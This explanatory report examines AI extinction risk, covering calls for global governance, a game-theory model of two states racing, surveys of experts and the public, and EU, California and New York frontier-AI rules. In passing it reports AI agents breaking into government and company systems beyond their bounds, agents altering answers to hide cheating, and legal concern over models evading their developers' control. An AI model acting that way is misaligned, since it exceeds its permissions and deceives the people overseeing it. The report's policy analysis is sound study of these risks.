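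The argument also has supporters outside the field. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, belongs to The Elders, a group of retired leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, she described ungoverned AI as "an existential risk to humanity" and repeated the group's May 2023 call for an international AI safety body. In a 2024 letter with the Future of Life Institute, The Elders asked governments for both an equitable pandemic treaty and global governance of AI, because no country could deal with the biggest risks alone. In the essay *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

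The Future of Life Institute has the most specific list of measures countries should take. In *Statement*, responding to the UN meetings as the institute's president, Aguirre (2026) wrote of "the urgency of our shared situation" and named four things that every country must do at once: license AI systems before development and again before release; make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives; halt the most dangerous work, above all on AI that improves itself; and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. A country can do any of these by itself, so the list is in slight tension with the claim that no state can contain the danger alone, unless so many countries act that the companies have nowhere left to sell.

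### Common exposure, unequal power

The break-ins of 2026 support the claim about borders on a small scale. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had got into an Australian government website in June and reached files that were not public. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. No government took part in that attack or the defense.

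Whether a much larger disaster would reach every country depends on the kind of disaster. An engineered virus would spread across borders as natural ones do. An AI system that took over the resources people live on would have no reason to stop at a border. But an attack that brought down one country's electricity grid might kill a great many people there and leave its neighbours largely unharmed. The claim that all countries share the danger is close to true by definition for extinction, because extinction kills everyone, but it gets weaker as the disaster gets smaller.

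The claim about containment is true of nearly every state, but to very different degrees. All countries may share the danger, but only a few can do much about it. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. If the United States stopped its own companies, most work on frontier models would stop, at least until others caught up, while the same decision by Kenya would change nothing. Bengio acknowledged this imbalance when he told the Council that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions. In a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, The Elders observe that the unintended consequences of such technologies often fall on people who have no access to or control over them.

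### A race between two states

The remaining claim, that every state would lose more than it could gain, needs the most care. Extinction would be worse than losing a race, but it is not certain, so a government that races weighs a likely gain against a disaster that may never come. An example with invented numbers shows how that comparison works.

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose between racing towards more powerful AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit worth 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 4. Each state that races also adds a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both states 100. The expected results, with A's first in each cell, are these:

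| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2 − 100*p*, 10 − 100*p* |
| **A races** | 10 − 100*p*, 2 − 100*p* | 4 − 200*p*, 4 − 200*p* |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by also holding back and 10 − 100*p* by racing, so racing is better for A when *p* is below 4%. If B races, A gets 2 − 100*p* by holding back and 4 − 200*p* by racing, so racing is better when *p* is below 2%. The same thresholds apply to B.

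When *p* is below 2%, each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. Above 4%, each does best by holding back, whatever the other does. In between, each does best by doing the opposite of the other, racing if its rival holds back and holding back if its rival races. Three values of *p* make this concrete:

| *p* | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race | Best choice for each state |
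|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 each | 9 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each | Race |
| 3% | 6 each | 7 for the racer, −1 for the other | −2 each | The opposite of the other state |
| 5% | 6 each | 5 for the racer, −3 for the other | −6 each | Hold back |

The loss of 100 is ten times the largest possible gain in every row, so everyone always stands to lose more than they could win. The states still race at 1%, because whether they cooperate depends on what they believe about *p*. That is why people who make the common-danger argument put so much effort into convincing governments that the danger is likely as well as terrible.

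At 1% both states race and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 6 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would help both, but each would be tempted to cheat, since a state that secretly raced while the other kept its word would get 9 instead of 6. The temptation is smaller at 3%, where cheating adds only 1, and disappears above 4%. So inspections matter most when governments think the danger is real but fairly small. Governments that thought it large would hold back without being watched, if they were sure of their estimate.

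In the middle range, the state that convinces its rival that it will race no matter what gets 7, and the rival, if it is sensible, holds back and gets −1. Each government therefore has a reason to sound less worried than it is, so its public indifference to the danger is poor evidence of what it privately believes.

The two states may also disagree about the risk. If A thinks *p* is 1% and B thinks it is 5%, A races and B holds back. B then expects a result of −3, but by its own estimate joining the race would make that −6. The argument therefore depends on both states being alarmed. Even two governments that agree about AI in general may disagree about whose laboratories are careless. In this example a state's best choice depends only on the risk its own racing adds, so a government that trusts its own engineers and distrusts its rival's will race.

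The thresholds of 2% and 4% depend on the invented benefits. Suppose a government sees being left behind as a calamity, worth −4 instead of 2, because it fears that the winner will dominate it. Racing is then the better choice against a state that races if *p* is below 8%, but against a state that holds back only if *p* is below 4%. Between 4% and 8%, each state does best by copying the other. In that range, two such governments would both hold back if each were sure the other would, and both race if neither were sure. Fear of domination therefore makes reliable inspections more valuable than speeches about extinction.

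The example leaves out competition between companies within each country, governments' ability to spend money to lower *p*, and the medicines a state might lose, along with power, by holding back. It also leaves out the states that build no frontier models. Such a state gains nothing from the race but loses an expected 100*p* for every racer. It would want both racers to hold back at any value of *p* above zero, but could only try to persuade or pressure them. This fits the list of countries behind the Call for Control, few of which are home to a frontier company, although many other countries without one did not sign.

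### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and pandemics

If the danger is shared and neither side trusts the other, it helps to look at how states have managed such problems before. The Center for AI Safety chose nuclear weapons as its comparison. When it announced the 2023 statement, it recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, had later called for international coordination to avoid nuclear war.

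States agreed to two kinds of nuclear limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Five countries kept theirs, and many governments still resent that division. The United States and the Soviet Union separately capped their long-range missiles in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

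These agreements worked as well as they did largely because the weapons were physical. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, and the plants that produce them are large and hard to hide. Satellites can count missile silos, and seismographs can detect underground tests. To verify the 1972 limits, each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. By 1987 they had agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile sites.

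AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours, and the same computers can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. A model's abilities show up only in tests, and Bengio told the Council that agents had altered their answers to hide their cheating. The closest equivalent to uranium is the hardware, because data centres are large, use a great deal of electricity and, by The Korea Times' figures, are mostly in two countries. Inspectors could count the chips far more easily than they could find out what the chips were computing.

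The first agreements between Washington and Beijing have avoided this difficulty by requiring very little. According to The Korea Times, the two governments agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check. The article also calls for verification against covert development, independent assessment of dangerous abilities, and joint monitoring of incidents with procedures for a crisis. Only the last seems close. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, as reported in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, a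 year before they limited any weapons.

An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties. There are good reasons to agree. Two governments owned nearly all the missiles and could sign treaties limiting them, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and profit from commercial uses, such as running call centres, that missiles never had.

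In one respect, though, AI should be easier than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons endangered both sides in the Cold War, but they did what their owners wanted, so each side could also gain security from them. A state gains nothing from an AI system that has escaped its control. Xi seems to accept something like this. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. But a useful model may also be dangerous, and its owner may not know this until late.

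Chemical weapons, Üzümcü's old field, are a closer match for AI than nuclear weapons are. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers substances that ordinary factories use to make pesticides and plastics, so its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military depots. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stock, and the convention's own investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed what it declared, but they could miss a secret training run, just as they missed the sarin that Syria kept.

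Pandemic rules rely on governments to report outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, a government must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours once it judges that an outbreak could become an international emergency. The organisation cannot send inspectors without the government's consent. In May 2025 its members adopted a new pandemic agreement after three years of talks. The United States had left the negotiations, and the members postponed the hardest question, which was how countries that share virus samples would get the vaccines made from them. The system keeps going because outbreaks are hard to hide, since sick people travel and laboratories elsewhere can read the virus's genes. An AI incident can stay secret inside a company for months. Albanese spoke publicly in late September about a break-in that had happened in June.

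States have usually agreed on such rules after being frightened. The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the pandemic agreement followed COVID-19. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gives more hopeful examples. Governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and set up a body against money laundering in 1989. The article also recalls that the OECD countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but the deal unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States on returning to office.

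In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release, Hendrycks urged people to discuss AI as physicists had discussed the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. That precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because those discussions did not prevent an arms race. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Both governments understood how destructive the weapon was, but neither believed that the other would hold back.

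### What researchers believe

Much depends on what people believe about *p*. The best-known figure for AI researchers is from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received that version of the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. These figures are dated, since they predate the agents that broke into other companies' systems, and they don't measure extinction alone.

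The 2026 study asked attendees a similar question before an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. People who go to an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most, so the tenfold difference mainly shows that the choice of respondents can make the number alarming or reassuring.

There are four newer surveys of specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the latest results from a standing panel of experts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned published AI researchers in October 2026. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* summarises an exercise by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the largest of the four, a survey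 by University College London (UCL).

| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A self-improving system poses a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat, 7.8% not at all |
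| MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 270 experts | AI causes over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| UCL, published 2025 | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

None of these surveys asked for the probability that AI will kill everyone. The best recent evidence on expert belief is about catastrophes, so citing it as evidence about extinction overstates what it shows. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more deaths than any other in recorded history, but more than seven billion people would survive.

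The Forecasting Research Institute's results are the most useful for the question of racing because it asked experts about both slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% in the rapid scenario and 1% in the slow one. They attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died.

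By 2100 the two worlds differ by 8 percentage points, or 4 for each of two racers. That is exactly the level at which holding back becomes the best choice in the example above. The match is a coincidence, since the example's benefits are invented and its disaster is worse. But it suggests that expert opinion is well within the range where a government's choice could go either way. The panel finished answering on 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

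Some people inside the companies are far more worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's own post, which put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. This confirms Sputnik's report, though the figure is slightly higher. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. These people are informed, but they chose to speak, so their views can't be taken as representative of the field. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

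*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported broad agreement among experts that the general-purpose AI of that time could not cause a loss of control, but no agreement on how likely one was in future. The incidents of 2026 have weakened the first finding, at least under the looser definitions of loss of control, and the likelihood of a future one remains unsettled. Experts now broadly believe that the danger deserves study, but their estimates of its size still differ by a factor of ten or more.

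### What the public believes

Ordinary people are more inclined than specialists to think that AI could destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought this somewhat or very likely and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The Center for AI Safety's press release for the 2023 statement cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The two polls were worded differently, so they cannot show a trend, but the belief was common before the agents of 2026 acted.

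In the widest recent poll, Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% in each country called the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, a substantial risk or a moderate one. On average, 12% chose "almost certain" and 25.8% "moderate". Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent.

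That majority is weaker than a headline would suggest. It includes respondents who chose "moderate", a word people also use for everyday risks, and without them the total would fall well below half. The fieldwork also began five days after Coxon's post, while the story was receiving heavy news coverage, which probably raised the numbers.

On trade-offs, the poll found that between 45% and 51% in each country wanted to pause work on more powerful AI, while between 31% and 40% wanted to continue for the sake of the benefits. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that in several of the countries a large share would accept falling behind other states if this made AI safer and more responsible. These respondents would hold back even while a rival raced, which in the two-state example is sensible only if *p* is above 2%. Nearly half of those who voted for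 Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, but Trump voters overall still favoured a pause over continuing, by 44% to 40%.

American voters seem less committed to the race than their president is. NDTV cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, in which 65% said that US companies should pace development even if China would not agree to do the same. Polls by advocates deserve some suspicion, because the wording of a question can influence the answers, but this result points in the same direction as Politico's.

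All of these polls took place in rich countries. UCL's survey reached researchers in more than 90 countries, but Karanam compares academia with industry and gives no figures by region. So there is decent evidence that fear of AI destroying humanity is common in North America and Western Europe, but these polls provide none for Nigeria, Indonesia or Peru. Bengio may well be right that parents in Shanghai and Chicago want the same things, but none of these polls included Shanghai.

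### Believing in a danger without putting it first

Surveys show that far more people accept the danger than rank it above others. In UCL's survey, 10.6% of the answers mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs, while 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human intentions, and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment. These last three categories total 8.4%, less than malicious use alone. In the Cybernews survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most thought the gravest dangers came from how people use AI. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

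These answers do not contradict the 5% median of 2023. The UCL team asked an open question about what worries researchers most, and someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still worry more about something that is happening now. The team also collected the answers before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's views. But people often treat the number of researchers who accept that the risk exists as the number who think governments should deal with it before anything else, and the result shows that this is a mistake.

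The public behaves in much the same way. In YouGov's survey, 85% of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people evidently believe that AI might destroy humanity and still find it useful. These attitudes may be consistent, since one person refusing to use AI would not make anyone safer. The small state in the two-state example is in the same position.

Officials who warn of existential risk from AI also worry about its other harms. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned in an open letter of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). He also called voluntary self-regulation insufficient, both for existing harms and for models that get round human safeguards. The former OECD official who wrote in IPS Journal complained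 that the Security Council had heard nothing about AI's effects on work and society, which she thinks can be just as serious as losing control of agents. Researchers have tested in experiments whether talk of extinction makes people care less about such harms.

People who hold the common-danger argument can reply that they never asked for AI extinction risk to be ranked first. The 2023 statement called reducing it "a global priority" "alongside" others, and the press release called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. Supporters can also say that countries can cooperate without ranking all the world's problems. In the two-state example, neither state has to care more about AI than about hospitals or climate change. Each needs only to believe that the expected loss from racing is larger than the expected gain.

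That reply works for the states that are racing, but the numbers in the table still depend on how each government ranks its priorities. A government that ranks military strength above everything will value winning at more than 10 and being left behind at less than 2, and may race at odds its neighbour would refuse. A government whose people lack electricity or doctors may see holding back as giving up something they need now to avoid a danger that other countries are creating. Both might accept everything in Bengio's speech about the danger and still refuse the same treaty.

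## The case that extinction risk justifies rules before harm occurs

A government that refuses a treaty can still make rules for the companies on its own territory. People who fear extinction want governments to do so before AI has killed anyone, whereas safety rules usually come after harm. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules, but nobody would be left to investigate an extinction.

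### Why not wait for evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, oppose restricting AI development. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they grant that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

The argument that rules can't wait for harm holds strictly only for disasters from which nobody recovers. If AI killed a million people, the survivors could change the law. So the argument depends on whether smaller failures will come first and people will learn the right lesson from them. Some have already happened. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed weak containment, and nobody died. But a more capable system might behave well until its first serious failure, which nobody would survive. Bengio's remark that agents had changed their answers to hide cheating gives this worry some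 support, although hiding cheating is very different from hiding a plan to kill people.

Passing laws also takes longer than building models. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added some after ChatGPT came out during their talks, but the Commission could not fine the makers of such models until August 2026. New York moved faster. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed a first version that December and the final one in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The break-ins at RubyGems and Hugging Face both happened after the legislature's vote but before the law takes effect.

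Slow lawmaking can also be a reason for caution, since a rule written in 2025 may fit only the models of 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while acting too late may leave people exposed. They favour laws that make companies disclose what they know and let public bodies check it, so that legislators have better evidence next time. This supports modest early rules, whether or not extinction is likely.

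### The expected-loss sum

The argument from high stakes rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths. A rule that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, averts 8 million expected deaths. If the risk is only 0.01%, the same proportional cut averts 80,000.

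Cutting extinction risk from 1% to 0.9% saves 8 million lives only on average. In one of every thousand possible futures the rule saves everyone, and in the other 999 it makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The calculation depends on counting this as equal to saving 8 million people for certain, and someone who rejects that step can reject the conclusion.

For those who accept this argument, even a very small risk of extinction can justify a costly rule. The last column below assumes that the rule costs $10 billion, an invented figure.

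| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths without the rule | Deaths averted by cutting the risk by a tenth | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 800 | $12.5 million |

American regulators commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. By that standard, the rule's benefits far exceed its costs at a probability of 1% or 0.01%, and roughly equal them at one in a million.

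A calculation that approves a rule at almost any probability of extinction deserves suspicion. This one assumes that the rule cuts the risk by a tenth, but nobody has measured how much any AI rule reduces the chance of extinction, and a badly designed one might increase it, for example by driving development to a country with careless laboratories. The table also counts only money, although rules can lead to deaths as well. About 60 million people die each year, so if the rule delayed by one year AI-assisted medicines that would have prevented one death in every thousand, 60,000 more people would die. That number is small next to the 8 million expected deaths the rule averts if the extinction risk is 1%, but it offsets most of the 80,000 averted if the risk is 0.01%, and a small error in either figure would then reverse the answer. Whether the risk is 1% or 0.01% therefore matters little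 for an inexpensive rule but a great deal for one that slows useful work.

### Can anyone know the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor think both figures are guesses. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works here. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. But AI has never caused an extinction, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor guides to losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to use a model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts from which to extrapolate, but nobody has such a model of technical progress and government. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

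These judgements vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among forecasters with strong records on other subjects was 0.38%. In the calculation above, the two medians give 24 million and 3 million averted deaths. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and the organisers paid them for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

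A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't settle who is right about extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster who always gives an event's true probability, and a rival who does the same but never goes below 1%. The rival overestimates every event less likely than that, sometimes ten-thousandfold. But rare events make up so few of the questions that these errors barely affect the score. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the perfect forecaster ahead.

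Their objection is political as well as statistical. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bars a company from releasing a model openly, it owes an explanation to those who would have used the model, and "an expert felt it was 10%" is a poor explanation. They also warn against counting all the people who would never be born as part of the loss. The loss then becomes so large that any probability above zero outweighs every other concern, much as Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of eternal hell was reason enough to believe in God.

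Hickman (2024) replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities remain useful because stating beliefs as numbers lets people check later who predicted AI progress well. She adds that numbers complement scenarios and verbal predictions. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has a stake in forecasting. Her argument is strongest for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. It gives little support to forecasts of extinction, because nobody could score them.

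A reader who commented under the essay gave a better reply, that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know whether restrictions would raise or lower it. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government but does not show that the danger is small.

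In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that very little was likely to change a forecaster's mind. The break-ins of 2026 gave forecasters new evidence, but only about containment. The criticism succeeds against policies that are worthwhile only if the risk is near 1%. It has little force against policies that impose little burden, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree, since they recommend policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The commenter wanted to add the condition that the policies also help if the risk is high.

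### A danger without a mechanism

Another objection is that the warning does not explain how the killing would happen, so it cannot guide a legislator. Some participants in the 2022 tournament, for example, imagined an AI that persuaded the operators of critical systems to hand them over. Others imagined one that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold, and killed everyone by accident. Some thought that AI would look for resources in space and leave people alone. Training operators might help against the first scenario but would be useless against the second.

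Legislators can partly get round this by regulating steps common to many routes to extinction. Fire codes require exits without predicting where a fire will start. Similarly, a law can require a developer to test whether its model helps people make a virus, attacks computers without supervision or evades the staff meant to control it. Testers can look for all of these, and each can do great damage without causing extinction. A route that involves none of them would not be covered. This approach also changes the reason for the law, since these steps would justify regulation even if extinction were impossible.

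### How a danger becomes an emergency

Securitisation theory explains how people come to accept early rules, not whether those rules are justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They left open whether a danger is real and argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone presents it as one and the relevant audience agrees.

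*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitisation theory to AI. In this theory, a speaker with enough standing for people to listen says that the survival of something valuable is at stake, usually a state but possibly humanity as a whole. If an audience accepts the claim, leaders can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or rule by decree. According to E-International Relations, a speaker alone makes only a "securitising move", and the issue leaves normal politics when the audience agrees.

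In the theory's terms, Bengio was the speaker at the Security Council in September 2026, the ambassadors were his audience, and humanity was the thing under threat. The exceptional measures he sought were international agreements and a licensing system. The ambassadors took the danger seriously but did not grant the measures, so his move has not yet succeeded.

An audience can also accept a warning and do little about it. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in 2023. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, she praised voluntary American rules seconds later, and within months pushed to water down much of the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch is a campaign group hostile to the industry, so this is a critic's account of her motives and actions. If this account is right, talk of extinction led to fewer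 rules.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses the theory to predict where such moves will work. A threat should be easier to present as existential when it is abstract and people have no experience that contradicts it. Extinction by AI fits well because nobody has lived through a harmless version of it. Commercial AI that people use every day should be harder to present this way. The polls are consistent with this prediction. Majorities think AI might destroy humanity, while most chatbot users find their own chatbot helpful.

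The language used to describe the danger also seems to go with different remedies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, scientific organisations and the press. They distinguish talk of threats, which involves an enemy and calls for urgent defence, from talk of risks, which involves possible future harm and calls for precaution. About 6% of the mentions of "risk" occurred together with "regulation", against about 2% of the mentions of "threat". Both words occurred with "militarisation" between 2% and 3% of the time. The sample is small and they selected it themselves, but the results fit their conclusion that managing risks leads to more lasting cooperation than identifying enemies. They also found that scientists tended to describe a danger to humanity, while government agencies more often described a danger to the nation. A government that hears the scientists'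 warning may therefore respond by trying to beat its rival.

Buzan and his colleagues did not mean securitization theory as advice. They saw security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, and in the long run preferred to return issues from emergency mode to ordinary bargaining. Once people accept that survival is at stake, opponents find it harder to question the drawbacks of emergency measures, and a government can abuse the powers it gains. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, observes that the scholar Nathan Sears nonetheless uses the theory to argue for treating threats to humanity as security questions, with exceptional measures to match. The difference between Sears and the theory's founders matters for AI because, under exceptional measures, the few experts who know how frontier models work could end up making decisions that parliaments normally make.

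### Systemic risk in European law

So far, legislators in Europe and the United States have handled AI through normal politics, passing ordinary statutes with definitions, thresholds and fines after the usual bargaining. Although they share a vocabulary, they differ in what they regulate. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words cluster in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health", and the whole network of related words centred on certifying products. In American texts, it was "robustness", meaning that a system keeps working under stress.

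The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the European market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely. The definition does not specify a number of deaths. The examples in the Act's preamble include help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation, so the term covers both future catastrophes and present harms.

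The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. In either case, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

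The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and those that follow it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must prove its compliance in other ways. The duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

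### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

The American states put a number on the danger. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

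- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislators gave biological attacks and loss of control as reasons for the law but did not mention extinction. The world's population is 160 million times their threshold of 50 people. They also excluded lawful federal government activity, which leaves out most of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe through war.

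The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts this definition almost word for word. The three laws compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Systemic risk, with no casualty figure | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
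| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of any covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
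| Position in December 2026 | In force for these models; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In California, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and manage risks from models they use only internally. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety employees who report a serious danger.

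This gives legal force to promises companies made voluntarily in Seoul, since a company that breaks its own framework can now face a fine. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the heavier duties.

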